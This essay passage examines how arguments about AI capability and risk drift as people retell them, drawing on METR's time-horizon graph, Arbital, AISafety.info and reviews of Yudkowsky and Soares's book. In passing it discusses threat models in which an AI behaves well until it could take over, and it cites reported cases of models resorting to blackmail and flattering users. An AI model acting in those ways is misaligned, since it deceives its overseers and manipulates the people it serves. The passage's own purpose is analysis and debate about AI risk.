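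The guide's restatement of the thesis is more doubtful. It says the core claim is that a long chain of causes connects AI's abilities to its effects on society, which gives people many chances to intervene. The authors call this "a very weak claim" and say that anyone who shares this understanding subscribes to the thesis. But they also believe that superintelligence is incoherent or impossible, and that controlling AI without aligning it doesn't seem particularly hard. A reader can easily accept the chain of causes and reject both of these beliefs, so critics who attack them haven't misread the authors. The authors also intend the restatement to hold even if AI learns to improve itself, but they concede in a footnote that they are more likely to be wrong in that case. Anyone who quotes only the restatement will omit that qualifier.

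### What a time horizon measures

METR has had similar trouble with a graph from its paper *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). The graph plots AI models by release date and *time horizon*. A model's time horizon is how long skilled humans take to do tasks that the model completes successfully half the time.

To measure it, METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to do a set of tasks as fast as they can. It averages the times of those who succeed, and relies on expert estimates for tasks without reliable human times. Each AI model then attempts the same tasks several times, and METR fits a curve to its results:

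chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here t is the time a human needs for the task, h is the model's time horizon, and β sets how quickly the success rate falls as tasks get longer. For example, a hypothetical model with a four-hour horizon and a β of 1 would complete 80% of tasks that take a person one hour, 50% of four-hour tasks and 20% of sixteen-hour tasks. Its horizon at 80% reliability would be only one hour.

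A four-hour time horizon refers to tasks that take people four hours, though it is often misread as how long the model can work alone. AI systems are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so a model with this horizon might finish a four-hour task in less than an hour, while a slow model could run all night and still have a horizon of ten minutes.

### METR's clarifications

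METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page that hosts the graph, includes a list of frequently asked questions. The first question is whether a time horizon is the length of time AI can act autonomously, and METR's answer begins with "No". One of the graph's main authors listed the same correction first in a 22 January 2026 note on the measure's limits (METR, 2026).

Other answers supply conditions that retellings leave out. The tasks are mostly software, machine learning and cybersecurity problems with clear instructions and automatic scoring. The human times are closer to a new hire's or freelancer's than to those of someone who knows the project. METR found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter on tasks that involve looking at a screen and using a computer. "Half the time" is an average across tasks, not the chance of success on each one. GPT-5 had a horizon of about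 2 hours 17 minutes, and on tasks of roughly that length it always succeeded at a third, always failed at a third and had mixed results on the rest.

The January note adds that a time horizon of a given number of hours doesn't mean people can safely hand every shorter task to the AI. Some work is worth automating only if the AI succeeds at least 98% of the time, and METR doesn't have enough tasks to measure reliability that high.

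These count as clarifications under the test of dates. METR had already written in its March 2025 announcement that it was "unclear how this corresponds to real-world impact". But METR has also revised its numbers. On 3 March 2026, it fixed a mistake in its statistical model, which lowered its estimates of recent models' horizons by up to 20%. People who had quoted the old figures hadn't misunderstood them.

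### The figures and their error ranges

The estimates have become less certain as the models have improved, because METR had few tasks long enough to be too hard for the best ones. In January, METR (2026) described an enlarged set of 228 tasks, up from 170, but only 31 of them took a person eight hours or more. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives the range for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and, although she works at METR, says she doesn't take the specific number literally. The estimates also depend heavily on the choice of tasks. METR (2026) found in March that leaving out the publicly available tasks cut the same model's horizon by 40%. *WeirdML Time Horizons*, which applies a similar method to a different set of tasks, gives a much higher figure.

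| Model and tasks | Time horizon at 50% success | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, METR's original tasks | 4 hours 49 minutes | 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6, METR's enlarged set | About 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6, METR's private tasks only | 7 hours 11 minutes | Not stated |
| Claude Opus 4.6, WeirdML tasks | 37.7 hours | 21.6 to 62.4 hours |

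In May 2026, METR added a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Its 20 November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), included much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays the main results from The Information: recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the length is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

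The trend is more reliable than any single estimate. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, while one plausible kind of error could more than double or halve the horizons themselves. METR's January note had likewise said that the slope mattered more than any particular model's score. It also stood by the first paper's extrapolation that horizons would reach a working month in 2030. That date now looks much too late, because a doubling every 3.6 months, starting from one working week in November 2026, would reach a working month by the middle of 2027.

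A steady doubling of the time horizon doesn't mean that the difficulty of the tasks AI can do is rising steadily. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, estimated how hard METR's tasks are for AI and found little difference between tasks that take people two minutes and tasks that take thirty. An increase in a model's horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore a much smaller improvement than an increase from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold on the graph.

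### A misleading word and a number without its conditions

The phrase "AI as normal technology" can mislead even when quoted word for word, because the problem is the word "normal". Avoiding that problem would have required a different title. Narayanan and Kapoor write that "AI as Technology" would have been better in an ideal world, but they doubted it would tell readers that they were offering an alternative to the superintelligence view. METR's "twelve hours" is easier to correct, because a writer only needs to add a clause explaining that these are hours of skilled human work, on self-contained technical tasks that the AI completes half the time.

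METR's label did contribute to the misreading, though. A "time horizon" of twelve hours sounds like a duration even to a careful reader, because hours usually measure how long something lasts. A name that mentioned human time or task difficulty would have prevented some of the confusion.

Misreading "normal" makes the essay's claim seem milder than it is, while dropping the conditions on METR's number makes AI look more capable. The second error has appealed to people with opposing views. The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026) reported in April that techno-optimists used the graph to claim that AGI was close, while worriers used it as evidence of approaching catastrophe.

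### Who took up the clarified versions

Some readers understood Narayanan and Kapoor's essay without the guide. In April 2025, the Berkman Klein Center (2025) introduced the essay with the comparison to electricity and quoted the sentence about not understating AI's impact. But that September, The Economist asked in a headline what would happen if AI were "just" a normal technology, and the added "just" brings back the reading that Narayanan and Kapoor reject.

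The newsletter version of Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology* now links to the guide near the top, the best place for it. Even so, the guide seems to have drawn less attention than the essay. On a copy of the newsletter's front page, the essay has what appear to be 503 likes and the guide has 131, though the guide had been up for less time.

*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critique from 2026, still has the disputed word in its title. Its author said they hadn't seen Alexander's similar reply before posting. The guide discusses that reply at length, so this critic probably hadn't read the guide either. Another forum writer tried hard to work out what the authors meant, and concluded that if they expect AI to be able to replace people in much of human endeavour within a few decades, "normal" is the wrong word. That objection is to the choice of word, so further explanation won't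 answer it.

Journalists have helped METR correct misreadings of its graph. In February 2026, MIT Technology Review called the graph the most misunderstood in AI, and METR recommended the article in a progress report. Sydney Von Arx, who works at METR, told the magazine that people were "reading too much into the graph". The journalist Derek Thompson quoted her remark in his own list of myths about the graph. The Star also told readers that the graph doesn't measure how many jobs AI can displace or how likely an AI takeover is.

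On 25 February, Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* (2026) reported that, according to METR, AI was "getting twice as good" about every seven months, but METR had said that the length of tasks that AI could complete was doubling.

Writers who avoid the best-known mistake often make the other one. In *How Long Can Claude Mythos Work Alone?*, Donahue (2026) correctly explains that a twelve-hour horizon doesn't mean the model runs for twelve hours, although the headline suggests it does. But he defines the measure as the longest human task a model can complete, leaving out the 50% success rate. The research group Epoch AI uses nearly the same words in a summary line of its *METR Time Horizons*. The omission matters because the invented model above, with its four-hour horizon, has no "longest task". It fails half of its four-hour tasks and still completes a fifth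 of the sixteen-hour ones.

After the November update, coverage again drifted from the source. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives no success rate or error range. It reports that METR had added tasks that call for judgment, such as designing an evaluation of AI, and that newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 are now what METR calls "borderline above the bar" on these design tasks. Faisal's article, summarizing the results two days later, said that no model had cleared the bar on judgment-heavy work.

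The graph's critics have often described it more accurately than its admirers. *The latest AI scaling graph*, a post in Gary Marcus's newsletter, acknowledges that METR's paper didn't claim to cover tasks in general and blames social media posts for generalizing the result. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* mentions that the time horizons are for a 50% success rate, then objects that the tasks are contrived and that METR timed too few people, many of them its own peers. *How to game the METR plot* points out that only 14 tasks covered the range from one to four hours, where the leading models made their progress in 2025.

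Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, also distinguishes benchmark results from real work. He compares extrapolations from METR's graph with data on how AI performs inside OpenAI and Google. At 80% reliability, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's own figure and 41 times as long as Google's. This gap is a serious problem for anyone who uses the graph to forecast how much of a company's research AI can do. But METR had never said its tasks were a fair sample of such work, so the charts in Naam's title are "wrong" mainly as predictions of something METR didn't measure.

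## FAQs and reference works: Arbital, AISafety.info and a book's online supplement

METR's list of questions covers one graph, and Narayanan and Kapoor's guide covers one essay. Three larger projects tried to explain the general case that AI could be catastrophic, so that people could look it up when they met a doubtful version. Arbital was a reference website that Yudkowsky designed in 2015. AISafety.info is a large FAQ whose makers also planned a chatbot. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Yudkowsky and Soares, is a short book with a long set of answers online.

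### Arbital

Yudkowsky pitched the idea to a programmer, Alexei Andreev, in the summer of 2014. Andreev looked for similar projects, found "a huge graveyard" of them and declined. He changed his mind in January 2015, when he was short of ideas for a startup. He tells the rest of the story in *Arbital postmortem*.

Each Arbital page would explain one concept, unlike Wikipedia pages, which Andreev thought of as lists of facts. The site would pick the pages a reader needed and put them in order, so writers marked each page with the concepts it required and the concepts it taught. For example, if a page on why an AI might resist being switched off required knowing what a utility function is, readers who already knew would go straight to the page, and others would get an explanation of utility functions first.

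This could have removed one of the main causes of drift. Someone who writes for everyone has to explain each technical term again or leave out whatever depends on it, which often includes the conditions on a claim. If the site supplied the background, a writer could keep those conditions.

The founders cared most about AI safety, but they doubted that a site devoted to it and written mostly by Yudkowsky would be widely accepted, so they concentrated on mathematics. Andreev recalled that Arbital, at its busiest, had about a dozen regular writers and between 50 and 200 readers a day. Most of those readers were redirected from Yudkowsky's old guide to Bayes' theorem, a rule for updating probabilities, so they hadn't come to read about AI.

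Andreev blames this mainly on a shortage of writers. Nearly everyone he asked wanted to read intuitive explanations, but almost nobody would take the time to write them. The team then tried to build a debate platform and had the same problem. In *What's up with Arbital?*, a 2017 update, he recalled that people who said they would love such a platform were imagining "someone else writing all the content".

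Someone the Arbital team had invited to write in 2016 explained in a comment on the postmortem why they never did. On a question-and-answer site for mathematics, they could help one person with a specific confusion and get thanked for it. On Arbital, they would have had to choose a topic, guess what an unknown reader would find hard, and make their page fit with other people's. They didn't want the clarity of their explanation to depend on pages they hadn't checked.

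That last worry is more serious for a contested argument than for a lesson on logarithms. In a modular reference work, unlike a single essay, an argument can drift without anyone editing the page it's on. For example, if a page on instrumental convergence takes its definition of "goal" from another page, an editor who changes that definition also changes the argument.

Another commenter pointed out that Wikipedia has many of the same problems and works anyway. The best reply was that Wikipedia relies on a fairly small number of people with unusual motives, and probably drew the first of them from an existing community of wiki users, whereas Arbital started with almost no such community. Readers of the 2017 update also complained that the site had seemed closed to them, because they had heard about it only through rumours and could only "propose" comments for a page's owner to approve. Andreev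 accepted that the team had probably made a mistake about openness. But he had approached many people directly, including keen bloggers, and doubted that less enthusiastic strangers would have written more.

The design also caused trouble. For a long time Yudkowsky was the site's only serious user, and he asked for features that suited his own way of writing. He wrote a 55-page description of the project, but several readers of the postmortem still couldn't tell what Arbital was supposed to be. The team spent months adjusting the prerequisite system with only about 30 pages to test it on.

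Andreev burned out, closed the company and arranged to hand the software to MIRI. Looking back, he thought AI safety had become respectable enough that the detour through mathematics was no longer necessary. If he worked in the area again, he would build an explanation site for Yudkowsky and others who wanted to write about AI safety. But he suspected that the real shortage was of "good content and people actually reading it".

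### Arbital's pages on LessWrong

By early 2025 nobody could log in to Arbital, and its pages loaded slowly if they loaded at all. That February the team behind LessWrong worked with MIRI to move the public pages to LessWrong's wiki, as they describe in *Arbital has been imported to LessWrong*. Yudkowsky alone had written about a quarter of a million words on Arbital, mostly on alignment. The old pages keep the prerequisites and reading paths that fitted explanations to the reader, but new pages can't use those features.

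LessWrong did adopt another of Arbital's features, lenses, which are tabs that hold different treatments of one subject. According to a comment under the announcement, they are meant to avoid a problem on Wikipedia, where anyone who thinks they could write a much better page has to overwrite the existing one, and its author usually resists. With lenses, a new writer can add a tab and leave the old text alone, and the tabs that readers like most come first.

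Lenses would have suited the dispute over the paperclip maximizer, where editors renamed one entry to fit one of two stories. But they make it harder for a page to serve as a canonical restatement, because a critic and a defender can quote different tabs and both be quoting LessWrong. The first tab may also have been put there because it is the most fun to read.

The LessWrong team also set a higher bar for edits to the best imported pages, especially those in one author's voice. This keeps the wording from drifting, but the pages can go out of date. For example, Yudkowsky called one of his concepts "context disaster", and the team has to explain in its recommended reading list that the current term is "misgeneralization".

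The same list shows how hard it is to shorten a claim without changing it. It summarizes the orthogonality thesis as "there can exist arbitrarily intelligent agents pursuing any kind of goal". This keeps the word "can", which retellings most often lose, but drops the "more or less" with which Bostrom qualified both the intelligence and the goal in 2012. Yudkowsky may have intended a stronger thesis than Bostrom's, in which case the summary is faithful only to Yudkowsky's.

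### AISafety.info

AISafety.info is organized around readers' questions and objections instead of concepts. Rob Miles, who makes YouTube videos about AI safety, founded it, and his team addressed a shortage of writers by paying some. Before a soft launch in autumn 2023, they ran two fellowships in which a small group of editors spent three months improving and adding answers. According to *Stampy's AI Safety Info soft launch*, the result was 280 published answers, with hundreds more in draft.

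Manifund's *Creating an interactive FAQ to explain existential risk from AI*, a funding application from the same year, lists about $46,000 from one funder and $54,000 from another for the fellowships. That is very roughly $360 per published answer, ignoring drafts and volunteer work. This is cheap for careful technical writing, but the expense recurs because answers need updating as the arguments and the technology change.

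Each answer has a button that opens the text as a shared document, where any reader can suggest changes for the editors to consider. The team asked readers to point out factual and logical errors first, then important omissions, and invited experts to advise on their own subjects. This is a sensible way to catch distortions, because the person who first made an argument can suggest corrections to the restatement, but it works only if that person takes part. The comments under the launch announcement were mostly about the site's layout and clarity, although experts may have left corrections in the documents themselves.

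One of those readers went through the introduction as a newcomer might. It began with the claim that AI systems had grown "increasingly capable", and the reader asked what they were capable of. A team member agreed that the passage needed work, and explained that they had to choose between leaving gaps in the justification and making the text too long for an overview. Arbital's prerequisites were meant to avoid that choice.

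In the application, the team also wrote that the project could do harm by convincing people that AI will be very powerful without convincing them that it is hard to align. This distorted version would leave out half the argument, and the remaining half is a reason to build AI sooner. There is some precedent for this. In The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, a review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, Kelsey Piper writes that Yudkowsky persuaded many people that AI is the most important technology of the age, and that some of them are now working to build it.

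Steven Kaas, who led the editors, reported 15,000 unique visitors in the 30 days before the launch. That averages 500 new people a day, compared with Arbital's 50 to 200 daily readers, although the two figures count different things. Kaas warned that the number was a poor guide to the longer term, since the team had barely promoted the site. It also can't be used to estimate reach, because nobody knows how many of the visitors had already met a distorted version of an argument.

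The team was building a chatbot to answer questions that editors hadn't covered. It searches a database of writing on alignment, summarises what it finds and cites the sources. In 2023 it was still a prototype, and the developers were trying to reduce how often it made things up.

A chatbot can answer a reader's exact question, which a fixed page cannot do. But no editor reviews each new answer, and two people who word a question differently may get different accounts of the same argument. Combining sources can also distort them. For example, Hubinger and colleagues define inner misalignment more narrowly than Bengio and colleagues define goal misgeneralisation, so a summary that draws on both could easily describe a view that neither group holds. A careful reader can discover this only by opening the cited papers. Psychologists have tested whether people believe what chatbots tell them,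 but on other subjects.

### A book that reviewers could check

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* came out in September 2025 and sold well at first. According to Zvi's *More Reactions to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, it reached eighth place in Apple Books' nonfiction chart and second in the UK. Rankings don't measure how many people read or finished the book.

Every chapter of Yudkowsky and Soares's book ends with a code that readers can scan to reach a web page of questions and longer discussions, which MIRI's communications team assembled. In *Hard Calls and Easy Calls*, Yudkowsky and Soares explain that they don't expect anyone to read all of it. They wrote the book to "cover the entire core argument" and left the supplement for particular questions and objections. Readers can also submit questions that the two have missed, so the FAQ can grow while the book remains a fixed text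 that everyone can quote.

Piper's experience suggests that too much was left out of the printed book. She found that it argues at length for three premises: a superintelligent AI could destroy humanity, it would almost surely want something that would do so as a side effect, and every existing plan to prevent this will fail. She found two more that it assumes without much argument. One is that nobody can soon build a superintelligence without giving it long-term goals of its own, so a vastly better ChatGPT that only answers questions isn't an option. The other is that it makes no sense to wait for more warning signs. In *More Was Possible*, Clara Collier also complained that the book didn't fully explain some of its premises.

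Piper was exasperated at having to check the supplement for steps missing from the book. In a footnote she conceded that the missing step was usually there, but added that even fewer people would check the supplements than would finish the book. If she is right, many people who own the book will never see the supplement's answers. Zvi, who admired the book, made a similar concession in *More Reactions to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He wrote that the underlying arguments answer one critic's objections well, but not always in a form that is easy to pick up from "the book text alone".

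Several reviewers used the supplement. *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, Kraus's (2025) review for the legal and security site Lawfare, quotes or cites it at least five times. Kraus credits the book's authors with admitting online that some comparisons with other technologies make alignment look easier. He also cites their claim that people can't tell good solutions to the alignment problem from bad ones, which matters because AI might help with the research. He still thinks three questions remain open: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would actually defeat humanity, and what will happen before anyone builds one.

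Kraus's review is good evidence that the remaining dispute isn't all misunderstanding, because he had read the clarifications and reports them fairly but still disagrees. The supplement may also matter more than its traffic suggests, because a reviewer who reads ten answers and describes them accurately passes the correction on to people who will never scan the code. But reviewers choose what to pass on, and Piper mentioned in a footnote that the missing steps were usually online.

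### Whether the argument needs a sudden jump

Readers often think the book's argument depends on AI's abilities leaping suddenly from harmless to overwhelming. Earlier arguments often did depend on this. The supplement answers with an analogy in which people try to enslave dragons, and it matters little whether the dragons grow up quickly or slowly, because once mature they will "look at each other and nod and then roast you".

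The answer is at least right that if AI's abilities rise by a tiny amount each month, there will still be a first month in which an attempt to take over would succeed. However fast AI improves, engineers can't safely test what an AI does when it could take over, so they have to rely on tests of AI systems that couldn't.

Barnett and colleagues quote the passage about dragons and reject it. They object that dragons don't exist, so nobody knows whether slow growth would make them easier to tame. They also argue that developers have made chatbots more controllable by releasing them, watching for problems and fixing them. Kraus also doubts that a clear line separates AI systems weak enough to study from the first ones too strong to stop. He suggests that the authors are "perhaps" assuming a sharp advance after all.

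That last suggestion overlooks the supplement's answer, but the objection behind it still stands. If each new system is only slightly more capable than the last, tests on the last one should be a better guide to the new one. Yudkowsky and Soares could reply that an AI which knows it would lose a conflict with humans has a reason to behave well until it could win, so its good behaviour may end abruptly even if its abilities grow smoothly. Whether that is likely depends on what training does to an AI's goals, which rereading the book won't settle. The supplement corrects the belief that the argument requires a sudden jump in ability, so readers can debate the effects of training instead.

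*Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (2025), an essay by Barnett and his co-authors, mainly criticizes Yudkowsky and Soares for offering stories and analogies instead of evidence. Yudkowsky and Soares compare training an AI to evolution, which selected people for having children and produced a taste for ice cream. Barnett and his co-authors answer that evolution could act only on genes, which hold little information compared with a brain. The usual training method, gradient descent, adjusts every number in the network, so developers should have much finer control. A commenter objected that developers can have access to every number without knowing what to do with it. Developers choose a fairly simple measure of success, and a fairly simple rule does the adjusting. Both points seem right, but neither shows how closely an AI's goals will match what its developers wanted.

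The essay is more critical of the supplement's list of evidence that AI systems have "alien" drives. The list includes a chatbot that praised Hitler, models that resorted to blackmail, and an update that made ChatGPT flatter its users. Barnett and colleagues reply that people do all of these things too. In a line-by-line response, *Mechanize Work's essay on Unfalsifiable Doom*, S.K. counters with the example of GPT-4o's fascination with spirals, which is much harder to find in people.

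The supplement also describes language models as noisy evidence about their own motives, because developers have trained them to seem friendly. That is reasonable, but it limits what the list can prove. If bad behaviour makes the theory of alien drives more likely, good behaviour must make it at least a little less likely. Barnett and his co-authors overstate the opposite case when they write that the theory most naturally predicts that people would catch today's AI systems plotting to kill everyone. As S.K. points out, no current model could take over or survive without people, so even a hostile one would have little reason to try yet.

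### Correcting the reviewers

Max Harms, an alignment researcher at MIRI, wrote a long reply to the blogger known as Bentham's Bulldog, who had reviewed the book and quoted its supplement. The blogger put the chance of extinction or permanent loss of control from misaligned AI at 2.6%. He gave five ways that things might turn out well and multiplied the chances that each would fail:

0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.8 ≈ 0.026

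The factors are the chances that people build superintelligent agents, that ordinary training fails to align them, that better methods also fail, that no near miss leads people to shut the agents down, and that the agents can win. Harms's objection to this method is a real disagreement. He thinks people who split an event into stages tend to pick moderate numbers for each stage, forget other routes to disaster, and so make almost anything look unlikely.

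Harms also accused the blogger of misreading the book. He says it argues that everyone will die if anyone builds superintelligence with modern methods, not that readers should be more than 90% sure of this. He thinks a non-expert who becomes as pessimistic as the authors after reading one short book has made a mistake. The distinction is logically sound, but the blogger's reading was natural, since the authors call their thesis "an easy call" and write that aligned preferences are "vanishingly unlikely". Reviewers can fairly ask whether the book justifies that much confidence.

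Harms had a better case on strategy. The blogger worried readers would conclude that everything except a ban was futile. Harms answered that he works on alignment every day at MIRI, and that the authors want a halt to give such research time to succeed.

This exchange went better than most because the two men talked. Harms restated the five stages in his own words, and the blogger confirmed that he had them right, acknowledged some errors and updated his review. Even so, Harms spent much of one section arguing that reinforcement learning from human feedback (training on people's ratings) would not be enough to align an AI. Another reader pointed out that the blogger had probably used the term as shorthand for ordinary alignment methods, and Harms added a note admitting that much of the section might "fall flat".

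### MacAskill and Bensinger

The philosopher William MacAskill, a founder of effective altruism, posted a short critical review of the book on Twitter. Bensinger answered it in *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and MacAskill responded underneath with a list of views he didn't hold. He also took up a correction to his own side. People often say the book claims that present alignment work is irrelevant to superintelligence, when the book argues that the work is insufficient.

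| View attributed | Correction | Disagreement left over |
|---|---|---|
| MacAskill wants governments to sit back | He wants many technical and political measures at once | Whether anything short of a global halt would help much |
| MacAskill expects little acceleration when AI does AI research | He expects a great deal, and calls it the key challenge | His best guess is three to five years of progress in one, and others expect more |
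| MacAskill wants superintelligence as fast as possible | He has written that the period of fastest progress needs slowing | He leans towards thinking that a little more speed now would be mildly good |
| Yudkowsky and Soares think current alignment work is irrelevant | They think it is insufficient | How anyone can be so sure that it is insufficient |

Every row of the table has an entry in the last column because the corrections removed some false claims and narrowed the remaining disagreements, but didn't resolve them. MacAskill puts the risk of an AI takeover at 1% to 10%. He could accept that the authors value alignment research and still see no case for their near-certainty, or for treating a global halt as the only remedy that matters.

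In a follow-up conversation that Bensinger published, the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris asked him how he had got MacAskill so wrong. MacAskill had written that the risk of misaligned AI takeover was "enormously important". Bensinger said the line hadn't stuck out to him. He remembered MacAskill being less worried about near-term catastrophe in the past, and thought the phrase might be a polite way of describing a risk of 1 in 10,000. Shlegeris added that people at MIRI often hear "this will probably be fine because of Y" as "Y guarantees that this will be fine". MIRI's researchers complain when others make the same mistake of dropping the word "probably".

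Bensinger admitted overconfidence but thought MacAskill had played down his worries, and that this would have misled most readers of the review in the same direction. Shlegeris disagreed, and said that AI models he had consulted also rated Bensinger's summary as inaccurate and unfair. Neither had asked any readers. The phrase "enormously important" was ambiguous because it can describe a 10% risk or a tiny one with terrible consequences. A probability estimate in the review would have prevented the worst of the confusion.

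By the end Bensinger believed that MacAskill agreed with most of what MIRI cared about, including the recklessness of AI companies and the monitoring of computing power. Shlegeris replied that the book emphasised a much stronger claim, that present trends are overwhelmingly likely to kill everyone, and that reviewers were entitled to answer that claim.

MacAskill had a practical reason to care about the emphasis. He had recently tried to persuade a potential donor, who was rich enough to double philanthropic spending on AI safety, to start giving. The donor took "AI safety" to mean stopping AI development, thought that would never happen, and was annoyed to hear about it. MacAskill guessed that Yudkowsky's TIME article was a big part of the reason. This is one anecdote and its cause is a guess, but it shows how a distorted version can cost money even when it describes a policy proposal accurately,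 because it attributes one man's proposal to a whole field.

### One text for a whole field

In December 2023, Barnett (2023), in *What is the current most representative EA AI x-risk argument?*, asked members of the effective altruism movement for one text he could answer. He disagreed with the usual case at many points and didn't know which ones his readers considered important. Two years later, *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* opened with the complaint that "no single text" united the people who worry about AI, and settled on the book as the closest thing to a canonical case.

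The complaint is partly about fairness, since a critic can never finish if defenders move to another version of the argument whenever one is refuted. Barnett and colleagues add that when evidence is awkward for Yudkowsky and Soares, the two maintain that their theory always allowed for it. They leave open whether the two men reinterpret their old claims or the claims were vague from the start, and consider the result the same either way. But the difference matters to a reader deciding what to believe, because if a claim was quietly revised, the original counts as a failed prediction, whereas a claim that was always vague was never a prediction. It is also possible that the original was clear and critics misread it, as happened with the claim that AI wouldn't understand human values.

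In *Disentangling arguments for the importance of AI safety* (2019), the researcher Richard Ngo counted at least six arguments and wrote that a person could believe any one of them without believing the rest, though they overlap. He concluded that the AI safety field needed to do more to clarify and debate its core ideas.

Simple arithmetic shows why this frustrates critics. Suppose there are six independent arguments for taking the danger seriously, and each has a 10% chance of being sound. The chance that at least one is sound is 1 − 0.9^6, or about 47%. If a critic completely refutes one of them, the chance falls only to 1 − 0.9^5, or about 41%. Defenders can therefore reasonably say that refuting one book doesn't refute the field, though the critic understandably feels cheated.

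The arithmetic assumes that the arguments are independent, and Barnett's co-author Ege Erdil doubts that they are. According to *Thoughts on likelihood of existential risks by misaligned*, he points out that economists who oppose tariffs give roughly the same few reasons. But he finds it suspicious when people reach one conclusion for many different reasons, because they may have started from the conclusion, in which case the sixth argument adds very little to the first.

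That post calls tariffs a cherry-picked example, since economists have a great deal of data on them and nobody has data on superintelligence. A decade ago, many researchers expected human-level AI fairly soon but disagreed about how it would come about. They shared a rough idea that computing power was growing and intelligence is a kind of computation, and the post argues that their disagreement about methods was no reason to dismiss it. Worries about AI might also share an underlying idea. The post therefore doesn't treat the variety of arguments as much evidence against the danger, but does treat it as a reason to be wary of high probabilities. This seems the right way to take Erdil's point, because people who disagree about how a disaster would happen may still be right to fear one, but it is odd for them to be nearly certain of it.

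Readers of the Effective Altruism Forum argued about the complaint in the comments on a copy of Barnett and colleagues' essay. One agreed that there was no single text but said critics can engage with several, as academics do. Another replied that the book was supposed to be its authors' most up-to-date and careful statement, so reviewers could reasonably take it as their case. The second reader agreed, however, that no single text or person represents everyone worried about AI, and that refuting Yudkowsky and Soares doesn't refute the rest.

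The two readers were talking about different things. A single argument by two named authors can have a standard text, and this one has had one since September 2025. A standard text for the whole field would have to hide disagreements. Alexander Turner, for instance, rejects the distinction between inner and outer misalignment that many others use to explain the problem, so the text would have to leave out either his view or theirs.

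Even for the single argument, the book hasn't given readers a single list of premises:

| Reader | What the book argues |
|---|---|
| Piper | Three stated premises about AI's power, its goals and the failure of existing plans, and two unstated ones about long-term goals and the cost of waiting |
| Harms | The claim in the title, plus two more: people may well build superintelligence with something like modern methods, and they should take dramatic action to stop until they have better ones |
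| Barnett and colleagues | AI trained by methods like today's will have alien preferences, and will kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing them |
| S.K. | A sequence of claims, roughly one for each of the early chapters, followed by a story and a case for international action |

These lists are compatible, but a critic who refutes one may leave part of another unanswered. Yudkowsky and Soares could fix this by publishing a page of numbered premises, each linked to the answers in the supplement that defend it. That would be much easier than writing a text for the whole field and would give critics most of what Barnett asked for in 2023. Other people who worry about AI could help by naming the argument they rely on and the text that states it best.

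Sceptics would need to do the same. As *Thoughts on likelihood of existential risks by misaligned* acknowledges, they also reach the same conclusion for different reasons. Narayanan and Kapoor think that people can probably control AI without aligning it, while Barnett and colleagues expect developers to improve its behaviour by fixing problems as they appear, so a critic has to answer both essays.

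## Steelmanning and the Ideological Turing Test

Clarifications, FAQs and books depend on someone writing a better text and getting misled people to read it. Norms of fair reading instead make whoever retells or criticises an argument responsible for treating it fairly. Philosophers and bloggers have proposed several such norms, with different requirements. One of the best known, steelmanning, can even produce new distorted versions of an argument.

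### Straw men and weak men

A *straw man* is a distorted version of an argument that a critic refutes in place of the real one. In an example from Aikin and Casey's *Don't Feed The Trolls* (2014), people suggest changing how American philosophy departments interview job candidates. A critic replies that abandoning the system completely would be undesirable, though nobody had suggested doing so.

A critic can also mislead an audience while quoting opponents accurately. Talisse and Aikin (2006) identified a second form of the straw man fallacy in *Two Forms of the Straw Man*. *How often do we (philosophy professors) commit the straw man fallacy?* (2008) describes this form as picking a relatively weak opponent and so misrepresenting the state of the whole debate. Aikin and Casey call it the *weak man*. Suppose a sceptic finds a post predicting that AI will rebel because it resents being a slave,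 refutes it, and concludes that worries about AI are silly. The post is real and the refutation may be sound, but the sceptic hasn't looked at any better argument. Aikin and Casey also describe the *hollow man*, an argument that nobody in particular has made, which writers often introduce with "some say".

Drift can turn a straw man into a weak man. "AI will deceive us" began as a distortion of the imaginary researcher's paper, but once thousands of people believe it, a critic who attacks it is answering real opponents. A post on Econlib credits the economist Bryan Caplan with the point that you aren't attacking a straw man if the person you're arguing with makes the argument. The critic is wrong only to attribute the claim to the researcher or to treat it as the best argument available.

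### Norms of fair reading

Readers who follow the *principle of charity* choose the interpretation that makes an author seem most reasonable, as long as the text allows it. This guards against straw men, but the author may have meant something less reasonable. Bensinger (2022), in *ITT-passing and civility are good; "charity" is bad; steelmanning is niche*, complains that people use "charity" to mean working out what someone believes, improving their argument, or being friendly. A charitable reader can also help someone pass off a revision as a clarification. Bensinger noticed that the word's ambiguity lets people drop a false view without much embarrassment, by saying they had meant the charitable interpretation all along.

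The game theorist Anatol Rapoport had a stricter procedure, which the philosopher Daniel Dennett made popular. *The best antidote for the tendency to caricature one’s opponent* gives Dennett's version, which has four rules for a critic:

1. Restate the position well enough that its holder says, "Thanks, I wish I'd thought of putting it that way."
2. List the points on which you agree, especially any that most people don't share.
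3. Mention anything you have learned from the other person.
4. Begin criticising only after doing all this.

Dennett admits that he doesn't always follow the rules himself. Harms came close to following the first one in his exchange with Bentham's Bulldog.

*Steelmanning* means answering the best version of an opponent's argument that you can find, even if the opponent never made it. Rapoport's first rule also allows a critic to improve the wording, but unlike steelmanning, it requires the opponent to approve the result.

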